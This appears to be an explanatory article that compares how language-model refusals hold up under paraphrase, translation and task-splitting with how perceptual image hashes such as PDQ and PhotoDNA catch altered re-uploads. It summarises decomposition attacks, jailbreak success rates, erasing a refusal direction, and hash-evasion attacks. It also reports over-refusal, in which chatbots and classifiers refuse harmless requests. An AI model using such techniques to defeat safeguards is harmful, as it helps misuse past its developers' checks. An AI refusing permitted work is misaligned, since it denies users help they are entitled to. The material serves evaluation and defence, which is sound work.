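# Keeping a refused request refused when it is reworded, translated or split up

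## What it means for a refusal to hold

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, and many add filters that block a request or an answer outright. Both are refusals, because the system does not give the help requested. A refusal holds if the system keeps refusing after a reformulation, which is any change to the request that keeps its aim.

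In a mild case, someone asks a chatbot for a glowing review of a restaurant where they have never eaten, to post under an invented name, and the chatbot declines. The person could then try a paraphrase, such as asking for a happy customer's account of an evening there, or a translation, such as the original request in Portuguese. They could also try fragmentation, which means splitting the task into requests that each look harmless and combining the answers. For example, they might ask what diners tend to mention in reviews, then ask for two sentences about a good risotto, then for a friendly line about the waiters. Any of these methods could produce the fake review, so a tester has to try all the versions together, as one variant set, to find out whether the refusal holds.

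When a social media platform takes down a photograph, the uploader may trim a strip off one side and post it again. The platform can keep a fingerprint of the removed picture and check every new upload against it. If the fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which changes little under light editing, this check can often catch the trimmed copy too. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes detecting known harmful content from identifying new harmful content. Image matching does the first. A language model faced with the restaurant request is always doing the second, even if it refused the same request a minute ago in another window.

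A model usually has no list of the requests it has refused. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message and the model works from that text. If the program leaves out an earlier refusal, the model has no record of it. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request and holds only that conversation, not a list of refused requests. Providers can supplement the model with monitors that look across conversations, but these have to recognize a refused request in a new form, a problem that matching a photograph by its fingerprint largely avoids.

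An earlier refusal affects later replies in the same conversation because it is part of the text. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) opened 30 ChatGPT chats by uploading a watermarked property photograph and asking ChatGPT to remove the text, then to redraw the room. ChatGPT refused both. DeVilling next asked in each chat for four unrelated pictures, such as a coffee cup on a wooden table, and ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests. It refused none of the 40 requests in ten control chats without the photograph. A request for a short Python program succeeded in every chat. One person ran this by hand in one interface, but a gap of 97% to zero is convincing even in a small sample. The only remedy DeVilling found was to start a new chat, so the study gives no evidence that a record of the refusal carries over between a user's chats. ChatGPT was also refusing pictures in general, which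 is very different from recognising the watermark request when it returns.

An earlier refusal can make the next one more or less likely, depending on the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) put 60 questions to nine commercial models, each asking for one unfavourable opinion about a class of real institutions. Some conversations began with the question, while others began with a much more extreme request on an unrelated topic, written to draw a refusal. After the extreme request, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered the question 44.0% of the time, up from 27.2%, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.2% to 0.3%.

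### Three levels of sameness

Whether a system treats the same request the same way depends on what counts as "the same". The narrowest definition is identical text. A list of forbidden strings could block exact repeats of a refused request, but adding a comma to the request would get around it.

A refusal can fail to hold even when the request is repeated word for word, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Jordan took prompts that a model had refused once, leaving out those from collections of plainly harmful requests, and sent each one four more times unchanged. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares depend heavily on how the replies are graded. Two other models did the grading, and under a looser rule for replies on which they disagreed, every tested model's share rose to between 21.8%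 and 34.5%.

The next level is same meaning. "Write a positive review of a restaurant I've never visited" and "I need a five-star write-up for a place I haven't been to" belong together here, and so do faithful translations of either. People see this at once. Software needs a number. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, use an encoder $E$ that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, placing sentences of similar meaning close together, and they measure the similarity of two prompts as

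$$\mathrm{sim}(x, y) = \cos(E(x), E(y)),$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They then look for pairs in which a model accepts one prompt and rejects the other although their similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$. In building their collection of about 10,000 prompts, they let a rewrite count as keeping the intent of the original at a similarity of 0.60 or more. That is a fairly loose bar, and a question about how websites catch fake reviews might well clear it when set beside a request to write one. "Same meaning", once a program has to apply it, is a cut-off that somebody chose, much like the match threshold in an image system.

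At the widest level, two requests are the same if the person asking could use the answers for the same purpose. A fictional character's diary entry about a lovely dinner at the restaurant differs in meaning from a review, but the person can still paste it into the review site. A split-up request matches the original only at this level, because no single piece means what the original meant. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a real-world pattern in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions. A model handling each request in isolation had no reason to refuse. Papers on hostile uses of splitting call it a decomposition attack. In the version the 2025 paper formalises, the attacker sends the pieces to a strong model that has safeguards and assembles the answers with a weak model on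 their own machine.

For any one person, each level includes everything at the level before and adds more. Only one text is identical to the restaurant request, but the request has hundreds of paraphrases in each language the model can handle, and there is no obvious limit to the texts that would serve the same use. The system also has less evidence to go on at each level. A program can detect identical text by comparing characters and can more or less judge meaning from the sentence, but the use depends on the plans of somebody the system cannot see. Image matching compares only how pictures look, which falls well short of judging their use. Ofcom explains that two near-identical pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not.

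### When a rewording changes the request

Changing a few words of the example can turn it into a request for help reviewing a restaurant "where I had dinner last night". An honest customer now wants help with the phrasing, and refusing would make no sense. A different answer to a reworded request is therefore not always a failure, because the rewording may have changed what the user is requesting.

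The customer could be lying. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to pick the response that works best across all of them. Answers then become "more like policies than individual choices". Claims nobody can check still matter, because they change who is likely to be sending the message and shift some of the blame onto anyone who lies. Phrasing can also change the intended answer on the same topic. In the document's example, the model can probably tell someone which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, since most people who ask are curious or careful. It should be more hesitant when someone demands detailed instructions for making such gases, even if the person could find the information elsewhere.

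Jordan took 265 requests that models refused on some attempts and answered on others, all of them asking for something usable such as instructions, code or a text to send, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten versions on all four tries. Jordan calculates that about 29 would have been answered every time if the rewriting had made no difference. The better reading is that the models answered a different request, though someone counting flipped answers could report 263 refusals that failed under rewording. Jordan acknowledges that the experiment had no comparison group of paraphrases that changed the words but kept the thing requested, so it cannot show how many of those refusals new wording alone would have removed.

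### Where a refusal can arise

A user whose request is refused generally cannot tell which part of the system refused it. An input filter can stop the request, the model can decline in its reply, or an output filter can stop the answer after the model has written some or all of it. The filters are usually safety classifiers, separate models whose only task is to detect harmful requests or answers.

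According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, classifiers on the company's Fable 5 model look for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. If they detect either, the user's request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability and so can give a malicious user less help. Developers who use the models directly get a response marked as a refusal instead, with the policy area named. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells them that a different Claude model will usually answer the request if they resend it unchanged. A refusal of this kind applies only to one model and its filters, so another model may answer the request even if it hasn't been reformulated.

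Published refusal rates often combine the three sources. Jordan used the codes that providers return with each response to separate them for 7,664 prompts from ten public test collections, sent to six models. On Opus 5, the input classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790, so the classifier accounted for about half of the refusals. Of the prompts it stopped, 517 came from collections whose makers had labelled them benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks. Output filters accounted for only four cases in nearly 46,000 conversations, although Jordan's count of input blocks includes some that occurred after the model had started answering.

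The source of a refusal affects which reformulations can get past it. An input filter checks only the wording of the request, which paraphrase and translation change. An output filter checks the answer, and a fake review looks much the same however the person asked for it, unless the answer is also in another language. If the request is split up, a piece such as two sentences about risotto gives either filter little to detect. The distinction between filters and the model's own processing is also starting to blur. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word.

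### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers call an input written to get help that a model would otherwise refuse a jailbreak. They usually score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks on which the attacker obtains the help. The name misleads a little. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the rate counts goals reached and not attacks that worked, and an attacker may have needed hundreds of attempts to reach one goal. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

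$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently has a one in a hundred chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 after 392 sampled answers per task and its rival scored 0.31 after a single answer, so the two scores don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, and drew 50 answers to each with the randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, with a different judge and one answer per prompt, had reported 31%.

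Holding is a demanding standard because someone needs only one variant of a request to get through. If a request has 20 variants and the system refuses each one 95% of the time, independently, someone who tries all 20 gets through with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Two other weaknesses affect the rate. First, the tasks may not be harmful. Among ten prompts on political activities in that same set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine. Second, the judge, often another language model, makes mistakes that differ from system to system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply with half of all tasks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

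A system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, and its refusals would hold under every reformulation. A second measure is therefore needed for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. DeVilling's coffee cup is an unusual case, since the request resembled nothing harmful and was refused only because of what came earlier in the conversation. The prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, are more typical. In Jordan's tests, the input classifier on Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of these prompts and the model refused another 6.2%.

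Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign, so that the classifiers are less likely to miss a dangerous request in unusual wording. The company says it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin mostly inconveniences users with ordinary questions.

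## How perceptual hashing recognises an altered copy

A hash is a short identifier that a program computes from a file, and the same file always gives the same hash. With a cryptographic hash, changing even one pixel of an image produces a hash that looks nothing like the original, which Ofcom calls the avalanche effect. If two cryptographic hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, so a platform can use them to block exact re-uploads with a negligible error rate. But this doesn't work for altered copies. A JPEG photograph saved as a PNG looks the same to a viewer, but the new file has a different hash and passes the check, much as adding a comma gets a refused prompt past a list of forbidden strings.

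Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, report that files passed between offenders often gain a watermark or change format, sometimes only because of the service used to send them. When software fails to recognise a copy, a police investigator has to look at the same disturbing picture again. The researchers conservatively estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

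A perceptual hash is computed from the picture as it appears on screen rather than its stored bytes, and a program can measure how far apart two hashes are. Perceptual hashes make it practical for a platform to keep removed content from coming back, which is known as stay-down.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Meta, then called Facebook, released its image hash PDQ as open-source software in August 2019, so the algorithm's exact steps are public. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that such hashes can show whether two files are the same or similar without the original image.

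PDQ begins by discarding colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the program combines them into one brightness value,

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.$$

These weights appear in *pdq hasher.go*, an open-source version of the program. Green counts most because human eyes are most sensitive to it. The program then blurs the picture slightly and shrinks it to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values. A large photograph and a small copy of it produce nearly the same grid, so resizing has little effect.

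Next comes the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern is a set of light and dark bands running across the picture, down it, or both, and the transform calculates how much of each pattern the picture contains. Leaving out a constant factor, the weight of one pattern is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{63}\sum_{y=0}^{63} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{128}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{128},$$

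where $f(x,y)$ is the brightness in column $x$ and row $y$, and the pattern has $u$ half-waves from left to right and $v$ from top to bottom. A landscape with a bright sky above dark fields has a large weight, positive or negative, at $u=0$, $v=1$, because one slow change from light to dark describes most of it. A picket fence puts weight on a pattern with many bands across. Individual blades of grass only show up at very high frequencies, if they survived the shrinking at all.

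PDQ keeps only a 16 by 16 block of low-frequency weights, which describe the broad layout of light and dark. JPEG compression barely affects these 256 weights because it mostly discards fine detail. PDQ then writes a 1 for each weight above the median and a 0 for each of the others. Raising the contrast multiplies all the weights by roughly the same number, so the bits stay the same.

PDQ measures the difference between two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the bits differ. Since half of the bits in a hash are normally 1 and half are 0, a bit that flips one way forces another to flip the other way, so distances are nearly always even. When Dalins and colleagues converted pictures to other formats, 94.85% of the hashes did not change, 5.01% changed by two bits, and none changed by one. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which is low for nearly featureless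 images such as a plain wall, because the hash has little to describe and could easily match that of another plain wall.

### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse, and Microsoft licenses it only to eligible organisations. The full method remains unpublished. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, set out the likely steps using papers by its creators and a Microsoft presentation. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It then covers the picture with 36 overlapping blocks, each six pixels wide and six high. In each block it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls in the horizontal and vertical directions, which gives four numbers. The hash is therefore a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, and the usual way to compare two of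 them is the straight-line distance

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

A PhotoDNA distance of 150 can't be compared with a PDQ distance of 150, because PhotoDNA measures how large the differences between two hashes are, while PDQ counts the bits that differ. Steinebach knew of no official threshold, so each user has to choose one.

Apple released NeuralHash in 2021 and proposed running it on customers' devices, which drew heavy criticism over privacy. It uses a neural network to convert a picture into a long list of numbers, which represents a point in a many-dimensional space. Fixed planes cut through that space, and each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of one plane the point is on. If the network places an altered copy close to the original, few planes will separate them, so few of their bits will differ. Apple has since changed the algorithm and keeps the new version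 confidential, so the published tests concern the first generation.

### The chance of an accidental match

The people who built PDQ reported that a distance of 30 or less is a good sign of a match. To find out how strict that is, suppose that the hashes of two unrelated pictures were 256 tosses of a fair coin each. At every position they would differ with probability one half. The number of differing bits $X$ then has a mean of $256 \times \tfrac12 = 128$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{256 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 8$. A threshold of 30 lies 98 bits below the mean, or 12.25 standard deviations, and the exact chance of a match is

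$$P(X \le 30) = \frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{k=0}^{30}\binom{256}{k} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-38}.$$

A platform that checked a billion uploads a day against a million listed hashes would make $10^{15}$ comparisons a day, and could still expect to wait far longer than the age of the universe for one accidental match.

Real pictures produce a similar average distance but many more close pairs. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The mean PDQ distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation was 8.2, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. But in 50 million comparisons, coin tossing should give a closest pair about 84 bits apart, and the closest real pair was 10 bits apart. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical byte for byte,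 so that pair could be two versions of one photograph. Either way, the mean and standard deviation are a poor guide to the rare close pairs that matter for false matches.

The coin-tossing model fails because photographs have similar layouts, with skies at the top and faces near the middle. When Dalins and colleagues averaged each bit over several large collections, they found that some bits were not evenly split between 0 and 1. They suggest that shared compositions, such as a head and shoulders against a flat background, cause this. A shared border also makes hashes more alike. When McKeown and Buchanan gave unrelated pictures the same black border, the average share of differing bits fell from 49% to 33% for an older method called Blockhash, but only from 50% to 48% for PDQ.

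Different pictures are more likely to match when the hashes are short. *MONET* (2026) describes assembling a large collection of captioned pictures and using pHash, the 64-bit method that inspired PDQ, to find duplicates. Some pictures that shared only their general layout and spread of colour had hashes one bit apart. Steinebach found a milder version of this problem with PhotoDNA. When he compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with the rest of a set of 160,000, the closest pair was a colour photograph and its black-and-white version, and the next was two shots that seemed to come from the same series. Pictures of giraffes that had moved their heads between shots ranked further down.

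Anyone choosing a threshold therefore has to test it on real pictures. If the average chance of a false match between two unrelated pictures is $p$ and the list contains $N$ hashes, an innocent upload will produce an average of $Np$ false matches. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) calculate in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that, with a list of ten million pictures, $p$ would have to be no more than one in a billion to keep the chance of a false match below 1% for each upload. That is lower than they could measure with nearly 100,000 images.

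### From a list entry to a removal

Suppose someone posts a private photograph of a former partner without her consent. She can have a hash of it added to StopNCII, a shared list for victims of intimate image abuse. A platform that uses the list treats an upload as a match if its hash is within the threshold distance of any hash on the list. The platform may then remove the photograph automatically or send it to a human reviewer first.

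Other shared lists work similarly. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists for child sexual abuse images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism keeps one for terrorist material. In 2022 Ofcom knew of no shared list for fraudulent advertisements or pictures promoting illegal drugs, although it considered such lists feasible. Platforms that use a list of hashes do not have to store the pictures, some of which would be illegal to possess.

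The reviewer's workload depends on recall, the share of true copies that the system flags, and precision, the share of flagged uploads that are copies. If 100 of a million uploads are copies of listed pictures, and the system flags all 100 plus 0.3% of the other uploads, a reviewer has to look at about 3,100 pictures, of which only 3% are copies. The 0.3% comes from one of Steinebach's tests of PhotoDNA, which used a loose threshold and 2,000 pictures of cheerleaders in similar poses. Those pictures were much more alike than ordinary uploads, but the set was also much smaller than the lists that platforms use. A stricter threshold would save the reviewer time but let more altered copies through.

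Reviewing is also hard if nobody kept the original picture, because the reviewer has nothing to compare the upload with and can only judge whether it breaks the rules in its own right. Ofcom points out that the lists are hard to inspect for the same reason. A hash does not show why someone added it, so an outsider often can't check whether it was added by mistake or maliciously. Normally, only a few trusted organisations can edit a shared list. This helps keep bad entries out, but a platform that finds one has to persuade somebody else to remove it.

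A wrong entry in a hash list can get an innocent picture removed from every platform that uses the list. Once the operator deletes the entry, platforms that receive the update stop blocking the picture, and those that recorded which entry led to each removal can restore what they took down. When a language model wrongly refuses a harmless request, there is usually no such entry to delete, although some monitors keep past prompts and search them for any similar to a new one.

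Replacing the hash method is much harder. Ofcom knew of no way to convert a list from one method to another, so an operator who no longer had the original pictures would need to build a new list. This helps explain why a system from 2009 is still in use, and makes it more important to know which edits the older hashes can handle.

### Which edits a hash survives

Steinebach took 2,000 of the cheerleader pictures, resized them to 400 pixels on the longer side and made altered copies of each. With the PhotoDNA threshold set at 150, the hash matched 98.7% of the copies after heavy JPEG compression and the same share after he halved their size. It was much less robust to cropping. When he removed four rows of pixels from the top and four columns from the left, 96.3% of the copies still matched. Only 16.5% matched when he removed nine of each, and none matched when he removed 19 of each, which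 is less than a twentieth of the longer side.

A looser threshold recognises more of these copies but also produces false matches. At a threshold of 225, PhotoDNA recognised 96.2% of the pictures with nine rows and columns missing, but 0.3% of the 2,000 pictures began to match a different picture. The results also depend on picture size. In a second test with 40,000 pictures, most of them 640 pixels long, PhotoDNA recognised about 87% after the nine-pixel crop at the threshold of 150.

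Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175 as a good compromise, and a lower one for services that check billions of pictures a day. He also mentions a widely quoted claim that PhotoDNA wrongly matches fewer than one picture in a trillion and misses fewer than 2% of true copies. He thinks those figures look unrealistic if the copies include cropped ones, and his own results support this.

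Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian child abuse investigations, counting a copy as a match if its hash was within a distance of 30 from the original's. After a change of format, 99.96% of copies matched. PDQ recognised thumbnails 256 pixels long almost as reliably, and it also matched most pictures with a short text added in the corner. It missed just over half of the copies with a large opaque logo in the corner. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture was enough to prevent a match, and once about 20% was gone, the distances were close to those between unrelated images.

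McKeown and Buchanan made the same edits to 250,000 photographs and hashed them with both PDQ and NeuralHash, so the results for the two are directly comparable. The table gives the average share of hash bits that changed.

| Edit | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality reduced to 30% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged to 150% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Watermark in the corner | 10.3% | 5.5% |
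| 5% cropped from every side | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Black border added | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirror image | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| A different picture | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ's threshold of 30 bits is 11.7% of the hash. The average watermarked copy falls just inside it, but results vary widely between pictures, so many copies fall outside. NeuralHash handles crops and borders far better than PDQ. However, its distances between unrelated pictures vary about twice as much, so it is more likely to match two different pictures at the same percentage threshold.

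PDQ does so badly with mirror images because flipping a picture from left to right reverses the sign of every weight in the transform whose pattern has an odd number of half-waves across. Those are half of the weights, and most of them move to the other side of the median, so the flipped picture's hash is about as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. The documentation for *pdqhash 0.1.1*, another open-source version, gives the sign changes and swaps that produce the hashes of all the mirrored and quarter-turned copies from a single transform, so a platform can compare all eight versions. Microsoft has also announced an update to PhotoDNA that deals with mirroring and rotation.

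Cropping has no such simple fix. The wave patterns are fixed to the edges of the frame, so moving an edge shifts the whole picture relative to them. Dalins and colleagues tried the eight versions on cropped pictures, and the closest hash was still about 57 bits away on average. Catching these copies would require a threshold of nearly 60, which would produce many more false matches. The researchers argue that substantial crops and rotations should count as deliberate attempts to avoid detection. That seems too harsh, since people crop photographs all the time to improve them.

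### Newer hashes

Recent systems use neural networks to recognise pictures after larger changes. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company in the field, compared 21 methods on a product catalogue of 98,985 images. They altered 2,000 of the pictures in dozens of ways and counted a success only if the correct original ranked first and the match passed a threshold set to allow one false match in ten million pairs. PDQ succeeded for 49.5% of the altered copies, or 54.6% with the mirrored and rotated versions included. The best learned method reached 75.5%.

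These overall figures depend on the mixture of edits the researchers chose, so they are a poor guide to how many real re-uploads a platform would catch. The results for single edits are more informative. Every method survived compression and resizing almost perfectly. After a crop that kept the middle 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while a learned method called SSCD did so for 98% of the pictures. When the picture appeared inside a screenshot, the best method found 18% and the older hashes found none. The hash of a screenshot is computed from the whole screen, and the listed picture is only part of it.

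Learned methods have practical drawbacks as well. One of those tested, a small version of Meta's general-purpose image model DINOv2, needs 12,288 bits per picture to succeed 61.2% of the time. When compressed to PDQ's 256 bits, it succeeded 51.9% of the time, slightly less often than PDQ with its mirrored and rotated versions. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) introduced DinoHash, a more compact hash based on the same family of models, and tested it on pictures that had been cropped by a fifth on each side, heavily compressed and changed in several other ways. In the 2026 comparison, a 96-bit version of DinoHash ranked the right original first for 77% of the altered copies, but only 24% also passed the strict threshold.

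In the comparison, the definition of a copy affected success rates more than the choice of method did. The catalogue contained recoloured and rearranged versions of the same photograph, which SSCD matched to the listed original in 139 of 216 cases and PDQ in 31. These matches are errors in a product catalogue, where a phone case in another colour is a different product, but a platform with a stay-down list wants to find recoloured copies of a banned photograph. When the researchers counted all such near-copies as false matches and reset the thresholds to suit, PDQ's success rate fell from 49.5% to 21.4% and SSCD's from 71.2% to 21.7%.

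### Deliberate evasion

Ordinary edits are not made to evade hashing, but someone who knows that a platform uses it can look for a change that greatly alters the hash while viewers hardly notice it. Researchers also study collision attacks, which alter a harmless picture until its hash matches that of a listed one, and inversion attacks, which reconstruct a picture from its hash.

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) limited how much the attacker could visibly damage a picture and how often the attacker could query the hash function. On 100 pictures, the most effective evasion attack succeeded 92% of the time against PhotoDNA, 28% against NeuralHash and 1% against PDQ. They conclude that all three algorithms are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with their results for PhotoDNA.

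PDQ's 1% evasion rate understates the risk for a system that uses the recommended threshold. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the bits changed, which is 77 bits for PDQ, but such a system would already miss the copy at 31. An earlier study they cite let the attacker consult the hash function up to eight million times and reported a 73% evasion rate against PDQ. Keeping the hash function secret therefore offers some protection, because an attacker who can't consult it freely has much less information. Ofcom notes that secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding and fixing ordinary errors.

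None of the collision attacks by Madden and colleagues came close enough to its target to count as a match. Their inversion attempts recovered something from PhotoDNA hashes of faces and handwritten digits, which have a similar layout, but no individual face was recognisable. The attempts failed with more varied pictures. However, Kazempourradi and colleagues cite other work that reconstructed recognisable images from all three kinds of hash and produced deliberate collisions against PhotoDNA and PDQ. A list of hashes is less private than it looks, especially when the hashed pictures are intimate.

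A defence published in August 2026 tries to protect existing hashes without replacing them. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, added it to eight learned hashes and attacked them with full knowledge of how everything worked. The average success rate of evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. The defence has two parts, and one of them works at the moment of comparison. The system adds random noise to both the listed picture and the upload, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A small change that tips one comparison is unlikely to tip most of them. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of the noisy comparisons vote for a match, then no added change smaller than

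$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At $p = 0.5$ the guarantee is zero, and it grows as the votes become more one-sided. The certified changes are very small, and the guarantee does not extend to crops or rotations.

Voting alone reduced the average success rate only to 43.8%. The rest of the improvement came from altering each picture slightly before it was first published, so that later copies would be easier to recognise. A platform could do this to everything it publishes, with some loss of image quality, but not to a photograph that leaked from somebody's phone and was already circulating. Voting also needs either the listed picture or hashes made from noisy copies of it, and a list with one hash per picture provides neither. With the defence in place, SSCD missed 23.6% of ordinarily edited copies,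 up from 0.5%.

One of the eight hashes, a version of PDQ built for certified robustness, ended up with an evasion rate of zero. Like a chatbot that refuses every request, it was useless, because it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without the defence.

### What matching cannot tell

A hash list covers only pictures that somebody has already found, so a new picture of the same kind has no entry, even if it shows the same scene from another angle. Finding new material requires human moderators or a classifier trained to recognise such pictures, and both can misjudge a picture's content.

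A hash also contains no information about how an image is being used. The hash of a private photograph is the same whether the woman in it posts it herself or a former partner posts it without her consent, although only the second is intimate image abuse. Footage of an attack has the same hash in a recruitment post and in a news report condemning it. This matters much less for child sexual abuse images, because possessing them is normally illegal for anyone, which helps explain why PhotoDNA and PDQ were developed for that purpose. For most other material, a match can show that the picture has come up before, but someone still has to decide whether this use of it is allowed.

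## Why rewording a request can change the answer

The boundary between requests a language model answers and requests it refuses forms during training, and developers have to test the model to find out where it is. The model has no setting for this boundary like the match threshold in an image-matching system, which operators choose and can change whenever they like.

### How training draws the boundary

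A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Refusal comes mostly from post-training, the shorter stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect example requests with good replies, some of which are refusals, and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, reduces the quantity

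$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the reply written for it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that reply. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own replies, and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

Neither step, in its usual form, compares two wordings of one request. The sum has a separate term for each example, so if the fake restaurant review appears in the training data only as a blunt command, no term covers the polite version. The model has to generalise, and many boundaries fit the same examples. A boundary might follow the purpose of a request, or it might follow the words and sentence shapes that happened to be common among the refused examples. Both do equally well in training as long as purpose and wording go together in the examples.

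Kim and Kim (2026) conclude in *Refuse without Refusal* that training a model on refusals with stock apologies makes it rely on superficial cues in the request. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 safety examples, varying only how the refusals were written. When each refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. But it also answered only 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words, and it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the apologies and kept the reasons, the model answered 71% of the harmless requests and still complied with 2% of AdvBench, though compliance on a second harmful collection rose from 2% to 6%.

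The requests in the training data also tend to be phrased alike. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) counted how many prompts in the public post-training data of three open model families ended in a command and how many in a question. Commands made up 59% to 87%, depending on the family and the training stage. These counts cover all prompts, harmful or not, but they suggest that a model sees few refusals of requests phrased in less common ways.

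### A direction for refusal

Like the lists of numbers behind NeuralHash, a model's activations for each piece of a request are a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{a}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{a}(x).$$

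Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$, $H$ is the harmful set and $B$ the harmless one. The result is an arrow pointing from the average activation for harmless instructions to the average for harmful ones. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the component along this arrow from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the arrow added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

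This requires access to the model's internals, so nobody can do it by typing into a chatbot. But every change of wording moves the activations somewhat, and one that moves them far enough back along the arrow can turn a refusal into an answer, even if the person didn't intend it.

Later work has qualified the claim of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of refusals, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacked an ability, or because the request was unclear. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's explanation is that refusals share a common core, with additional components that shape the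 style of each kind.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which the models mostly refused, with harmless requests, which they mostly answered. Their arrow could therefore reflect the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last word of the user's text, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. A few positions later, after the formatting that chat software adds, they grouped by whether the model refused.

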